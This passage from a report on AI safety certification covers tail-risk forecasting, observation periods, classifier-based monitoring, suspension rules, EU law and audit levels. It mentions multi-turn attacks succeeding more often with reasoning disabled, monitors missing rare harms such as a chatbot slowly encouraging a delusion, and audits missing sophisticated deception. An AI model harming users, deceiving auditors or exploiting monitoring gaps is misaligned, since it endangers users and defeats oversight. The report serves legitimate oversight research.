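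Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes and models they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72 percent. An issuer would prefer forecasts that err on the high side, but a tenfold error is still large when the certificate depends on whether a rate is above or below a limit.

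Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled many replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how badly the method can do when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The highest test scores then come from other prompts and don't reflect the dangerous ones. On real user messages marked as toxic in a public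 collection, the method underestimated how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

One proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. Such training makes a short test more informative, but an outside issuer can't retrain a product, and improvement on one kind of failure isn't evidence of improvement on another.

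Other recent evidence is more encouraging but extrapolates less far beyond the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts using 30 percent of 7,725 queries as the test and the other 70 percent as simulated use. The simulated use was little more than twice the size of the test, and the queries came from only 309 requests, each paraphrased 25 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for extreme failures and then estimates how common they would be among ordinary prompts. Its experiments on 12 models look at replies that use excessive computing resources, which are easier to measure than harm to a person.

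A forecast is probably most useful to an issuer as a reason to refuse a certificate. If a forecast from 900 clean results predicts a serious failure in the next 90,000, more testing or a repair should come before certification. A reassuring forecast deserves less weight, because it could also result from tests that left out a kind of prompt that causes failures.

### Periods set by rule

None of these methods can reveal an effect that takes six months to appear. Other fields have dealt with this by fixing a minimum period, and medicine has explained its reasons most clearly. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline on medicines that people will take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It sets three levels of exposure before approval:

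- About 1,500 people take the medicine for any length of time.
- Between 300 and 600 take it for six months.
- At least 100 take it for a year.

The six-month group exists because the available evidence suggested that most harmful effects first appear, and are most frequent, within the first few months. It is large enough to show whether effects that occur in roughly 0.5 to 5 percent of patients become more or less common over time. The one-year group is meant to detect serious effects that appear only later. If none of its 100 members has a serious reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the one-year risk.

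According to the guideline, the choice of 100 people was largely a judgement about what was detectable and practical. Testing before approval is also not expected to describe harms that affect fewer than one patient in a thousand. If animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, researchers need more patients, a longer study or both. They may also need more when the drug's benefit is small.

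A similar scheme for chatbots would count people or accounts as trials, following many of them briefly and a smaller number for months. The declines that researchers have already found in long conversations would justify more than the minimum, by the guideline's reasoning about related drugs. AI lacks the evidence about timing that the medical periods are based on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 mainly concerned whether results hold over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. One person screened the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is large.

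In the American SOC 2 scheme for auditing companies' data controls, a Type I report covers whether a company has suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months, because a company can design a good control and then fail to carry it out. The period needs to suit how often the control operates, since an auditor who watches for three months will see a quarterly review of staff access only once.

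Most AI safety certificates resemble a Type I report, because they describe a system at the time testers examined it. A Type II equivalent would cover several months of real use. It would have to include a count of harms as well as a check of procedures, because a company could carry out every control on schedule while its chatbot kept giving dangerous advice.

The evaluation periods mentioned in AI policy discussions are usually the time evaluators have to work, rather than the amount of use they observe. The 20 business days in the evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, are working time for outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers giving evaluators adequate time. More working days let evaluators design better tests and read more logs, but they could still spend all 20 days on one-turn conversations.

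### When the product is replaced first

The main objection to long observation is that AI products may not last long enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and was due to remove it from ChatGPT in October. If a one-year study had begun on release day, the model would have left ChatGPT halfway through. A six-month study would have led to a certificate at about the time users lost access. Requiring a year of evidence before release would be worse, because it would keep people on older systems that may be less safe.

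Each model version is used for only a short time, which reduces the need for some evidence. For example, nobody has to know how GPT-5.5 would behave in its second year in ChatGPT. But users stay when the model changes, and they may keep their saved memories and their habit of relying on the product. The relevant period for effects that build up in a person or an account can therefore span several versions.

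One reply to the objection is to pool evidence from those versions. Suppose each of six successive versions has 50,000 conversations without harm. The newest version's conversations alone put an upper limit of 0.006 percent on its harm rate. Pooling all 300,000 conversations lowers the limit to 0.001 percent, but only if every version has the same harm rate. A compromise is to count each conversation with an earlier version as a fraction of one with the newest. If that fraction is 0.2, the effective total is 100,000 conversations and the limit is 0.003 percent.

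Justifying w is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can build trust through a series of small improvements, each left in use long enough to produce a convincing record. But they say this works only if the designers understand how changing one part affects the rest, and even then they don't think it can support the most demanding claims. Developers can't yet predict how retraining a language model will affect all its behaviour. An issuer could at least estimate w by checking how well each version's harm rate predicted the next one's. The record so far is mixed. On average, the previous model's rates predicted GPT-5.4's at least as well as OpenAI's simulations did, but some behaviours became much more or less common between versions.

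Another reply is to gather the evidence during a limited release. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 ends in harm, an issuer needs about 300,000 conversations without harm. A service that would have a million conversations a day at full scale could open to 1 percent of its users and collect that many in 30 days. If the true rate were one in 10,000, about 30 of those conversations would end in harm, compared with about 3,000 in a month of full release.

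Littlewood and Strigini's formula can also help set the pace of expansion. After t₀ clean conversations, an observer with no other information should expect a 50 percent chance of getting through another t₀ without harm, but a 90 percent chance of getting through t₀ ÷ 9. Without other evidence of safety, doubling the exposure at each stage therefore carries a 50 percent chance of harm each time. The method still exposes some people to an uncertified product, and the first 1 percent may differ from everyone else, especially if they volunteered. If a harm is so severe that even one case is unacceptable, waiting for failures among a small group isn't a reasonable way to measure its rate.

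The remaining option is to certify less. After a month of limited release, an issuer could state that it had watched 300,000 conversations with one version and that reviewers had found no serious harm. It would also state that reviewers would have caught an estimated 80 percent of such cases and that no account was more than 30 days old. The upper limit on the rate of serious harm would then be about one conversation in 80,000. The issuer could make that claim well before the product was withdrawn, and a buyer who expected customers to use it for six months could see that there was no evidence about the last five.

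## Keeping a certificate valid after release

A certificate based on a month of limited release describes one version of a product, used by one group of people who tried the attacks known that month. All of these can change, so a certificate that was accurate when the issuer signed it can become false even if no one made a mistake, sometimes without the issuer finding out.

### What makes an accurate certificate false

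Of all the changes to a product, an issuer is most likely to hear about a new model version, because developers usually announce new models. But developers may also make smaller updates without changing the product's name.

Changes to the system prompt or settings are harder to see from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "configuration drift" for changes that make an audit out of date without altering the model. Examples include a looser filter, a different safety classifier, and new rules about which users' requests go to which model. Such changes can have large effects. Cisco found that turning off reasoning doubled the success of multi-turn attacks on a Grok model. An issuer would normally learn of such changes only if its contract required the company to report them.

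Companies advertise new tools and memory features, so an issuer can watch for those. The issuer is less likely to learn that a customer has connected its own payment system to a certified agent. A product's behaviour can also change without any update as its memory fills up.

New attack methods and new users can make a certificate outdated even if the product hasn't changed. The issuer can retest after researchers publish an attack, but criminals may keep other attacks secret. If a chatbot certified for office workers becomes popular with teenagers, the developer could see the shift in its logs, but the issuer would have no direct way to notice.

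Issuers don't have to rely entirely on the company's word that the model is unchanged. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's output and use them to check that the deployed model is the one they audited. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not whether the product had become more dangerous.

### Estimating harm from live use

To monitor a chatbot, the developer first needs to keep records of whole conversations, including the model version and settings used for each reply. For an agent, the developer also needs to keep the tool calls and their results.

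Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so reviewers need a sample. If 5 percent of conversations go past 50 turns, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 long ones. Reviewers can instead draw 500 from each group and weight the results:

overall harm rate = 0.95 × rate in short conversations + 0.05 × rate in long ones

This gives them ten times as many long conversations to study.

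Even a sample of this kind is too small to measure a rare harm, so developers use automatic classifiers to search all the traffic. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, which is 100 a day, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it flags:

- 90 of the 100 harmful conversations
- 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones

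The classifier flags 10,089 conversations in total, or about 1 percent of all conversations. Treating that share as the harm rate would overstate it a hundredfold. False alarms distort the estimate this much only when harm is rare. If 5 percent of conversations were harmful, the same classifier would flag 5.45 percent, which is close to the true rate.

A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

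p = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here a is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, s is the share of harmful ones it catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. With the exact values, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.01 percent. But if f is really 1 percent and the issuer believes it is 0.98 percent, the estimate more than triples. If the issuer believes it is 1.02 percent, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 conversations that people had already judged harmless.

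Human reviewers can avoid this problem by reading the flagged conversations and discarding the false alarms. At two minutes per conversation, reading them all would take 336 hours a day. If reviewers read a random tenth, they would find about nine genuine cases a day, or 270 a month, which is enough to estimate reasonably well how many genuine cases the classifier catches.

Finding the harmful conversations that the classifier misses is harder. In this example, there are ten a day among the almost 990,000 conversations it didn't flag. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and found nothing wrong, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 990 harmful conversations a day.

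The issuer therefore has to estimate s by planting failures. If the classifier flags 180 of 200 planted conversations, it probably catches 85 to 93 percent, and the 90 confirmed cases a day imply a true total of about 96 to 106. The classifier might still miss kinds of failure nobody thought to plant, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a delusion over 300 messages.

Incident reports from users, relatives and doctors can reveal harms that don't appear in any transcript, as when someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice a week later. They can't be used to calculate a harm rate, because many people never report harm, and a sudden rise in reports may follow a news story instead of a change in the product. They mainly help reviewers decide what to search for in the logs and what kinds of failure to plant.

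### When to suspend a certificate

The issuer should decide before release what evidence would end the certificate, because both it and the company will later have reasons to explain away bad results. For example, if a certificate claims that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 ends in harm, the issuer could check 100,000 random conversations each month, thoroughly enough to find every harmful one, and suspend the certificate if it finds 16 or more.

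| True harm rate | Average failures found per month | Chance of suspension in one month | Chance of suspension within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 5 | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Exactly at the limit | 10 | 4.9% | 45% |
| Twice the limit | 20 | 84% | Over 99.9% |

In the first month, this rule would usually catch a product with twice the permitted rate. A product exactly at the limit would have a 4.9 percent chance of losing its certificate each month, and so an almost even chance of losing it within a year. Companies would therefore have a reason to aim well below the limit, which is probably good. An issuer that wanted fewer suspensions of products at the limit could use an anytime-valid method, but it would react more slowly to real problems.

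Rates are a poor basis for decisions about the most severe harms. A single death that investigators link to a chatbot could justify suspending its certificate while they work out whether the cause is likely to recur. The issuer could then restore the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it permanently.

Ending a certificate doesn't take a product off the market. In the European Union's AI Act, "withdrawal" means preventing further supply of a system and "recall" means taking it out of service or disabling it, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer can switch off a chatbot on its own servers within minutes but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

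### What European law requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas such as recruitment and education (Annex III) and safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I). A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside both groups.

A company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, called the provider, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. After release, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but Article 72 does not specify a sample size or the harm rate that would trigger action.

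Providers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can therefore avoid reassessment for some updates by planning them in the original assessment. This is sensible if the plan describes a specific update and how the provider will test it, but a vague plan to "improve the model regularly" would defeat the purpose of reassessment. New attack methods don't count as modifications because they don't change the system, so only monitoring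 can catch their effects.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

The postponement doesn't mention the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats them as in force since 2 August 2026 for some product-related systems. But they may have little effect yet, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although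 those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

This exemption gives providers an incentive to leave old systems alone, because they could lose the exemption by redesigning a system to make it safer.

### What happened to approved medicines

New safety concerns can emerge after a drug is approved, even though drug approval is far more demanding than a short AI safety certification. Downing, Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32 percent had at least one safety event after approval, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. These events were withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety communications. The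 median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Trials before approval are too small and short to reveal every safety problem. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the researchers, as reported by the medical news site MDedge. A later safety event doesn't necessarily mean the approval was a mistake, because a drug can still do more good than harm. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Nearly all the others gave doctors and patients new information about a drug that stayed on sale.

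Issuers of AI safety certificates could respond the same way. If monitoring showed that a certified chatbot became unsafe after 100 turns, the issuer could restrict the certificate to shorter conversations and notify everyone who relied on it.

The time scale of drug monitoring doesn't carry over to chatbots so easily. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so evidence from its fourth year still applies to the product that regulators approved. A chatbot may have gone through several models by then. But the developer of a popular chatbot could discover a rare harm far sooner than a drug company could, unless it takes years to develop in a person.

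Cancer drugs approved early are a closer comparison to AI products released on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 and found that 36 (69 percent) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The 69 percent is not directly comparable with the 32 percent because it includes ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52. Still, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety events afterwards, so issuers who certify on less evidence should plan for more monitoring.

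### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Higher levels rely less on what the company tells the auditor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Undisclosed systems, or practices that differ from company documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
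| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

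They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and say the cost estimates are very uncertain.

The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Stating the time and access involved makes the limits of the claim clear. However, an audit's level doesn't determine how many long conversations anyone has examined. An auditor could spend years verifying a company's claims without learning the harm rate at turn 150 of a conversation if the company had made no claim about it.

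The proposal's plan for keeping certifications current is more directly useful to issuers. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would continuously monitor settings and user behaviour. Each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration. If any of these changed materially, the certification would be downgraded automatically until auditors had reviewed the change.

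Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what counts as a material change. An issuer could rerun a fixed set of prompts after each update and treat a clear rise in failures as a material change, but detecting a small rise would take thousands of prompts per version.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and could benefit if auditing became more common. This doesn't undermine the paper's account of how audits go out of date.

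### Expiry by date, change or evidence

An expiry date is the simplest rule because it doesn't depend on the company reporting anything, but choosing the date is difficult. If a product changes materially at random times, about once every three months on average, a certificate has a 72 percent chance of still describing it after one month, 37 percent after three months and 2 percent after twelve. An annual certificate for such a product needs checks in between, like AIUC-1's quarterly retests.

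Ending a certificate when the product changes prevents it from remaining valid for a version that no longer exists. But this rule depends on companies disclosing changes, and it gives them a reason to describe large changes as small. It can also discourage safety repairs, because a developer who finds a dangerous flaw might hesitate to fix it if the fix would end the certificate. The issuer could allow urgent repairs under a provisional certificate, with a deadline for retesting.

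Expiry by evidence, as in the monthly suspension rule, can respond to new attacks and new users even when the product hasn't changed. But poor monitoring finds few failures, so a company that monitored less carefully would keep its certificate longer. To prevent this, the certificate should also lapse if the company stops supplying enough data or the classifier catches too few planted failures.

Issuers can combine the rules and end the certificate when any one of them applies. The expiry date then ends the certificate even if nobody has reported a change or noticed a harm.

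### Limiting harm before anyone detects it

Even the best monitoring detects a failure only after someone has been exposed to it. Releasing a new version in stages can limit the damage.

Suppose monitors need to see 20 harmful conversations before they recognise a problem, and the developer then takes 14 days to fix it. If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a full release with a million conversations a day would produce the first 20 in about five hours and another 1,400 before the fix. A release to 1 percent of the traffic would take 20 days to produce the first 20, but only 14 more would follow before the fix. The staged release helps mostly by limiting harm while the developer responds, so a developer that could switch everyone back to the old version within an hour would gain much less from it.

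If developers choose the first users in a staged release at random, they can compare the new version with the old one over the same period. This helps separate the effect of the update from changes in how people use the product. Staged release helps less with attackers who wait for the full launch, or with harms that take longer than the trial to develop.

### Private conversations and company data

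Monitoring also means someone may read what people tell a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages or crimes. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software screen conversations first, removing names before anyone reads them, and deleting the sampled conversations afterwards. These steps don't guarantee anonymity, because the details of a story can identify a person even without a name.

Protecting privacy sometimes leaves gaps in the evidence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring under the AI Act should not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. There are good reasons for that exception, but it removes evidence about uses in which an error could help put someone in prison. A certificate should identify any group of users whose conversations the monitors couldn't examine, and make no claim about it.

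Developers hold the logs and usually choose the sample, the classifier and the definition of harm, so an issuer that receives only a summary has little way to check it. Outside auditors could draw the sample themselves, run their own classifier on the company's computers and take away only the counts. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software for evaluations that protect both sides' information, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

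Regulators can also compel access in some cases. For systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain how the systems work, provide access to them and preserve relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. Private issuers have no such powers, but they can make access a condition of certification. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a company did so, the issuer could suspend its certificate until it provided the data.
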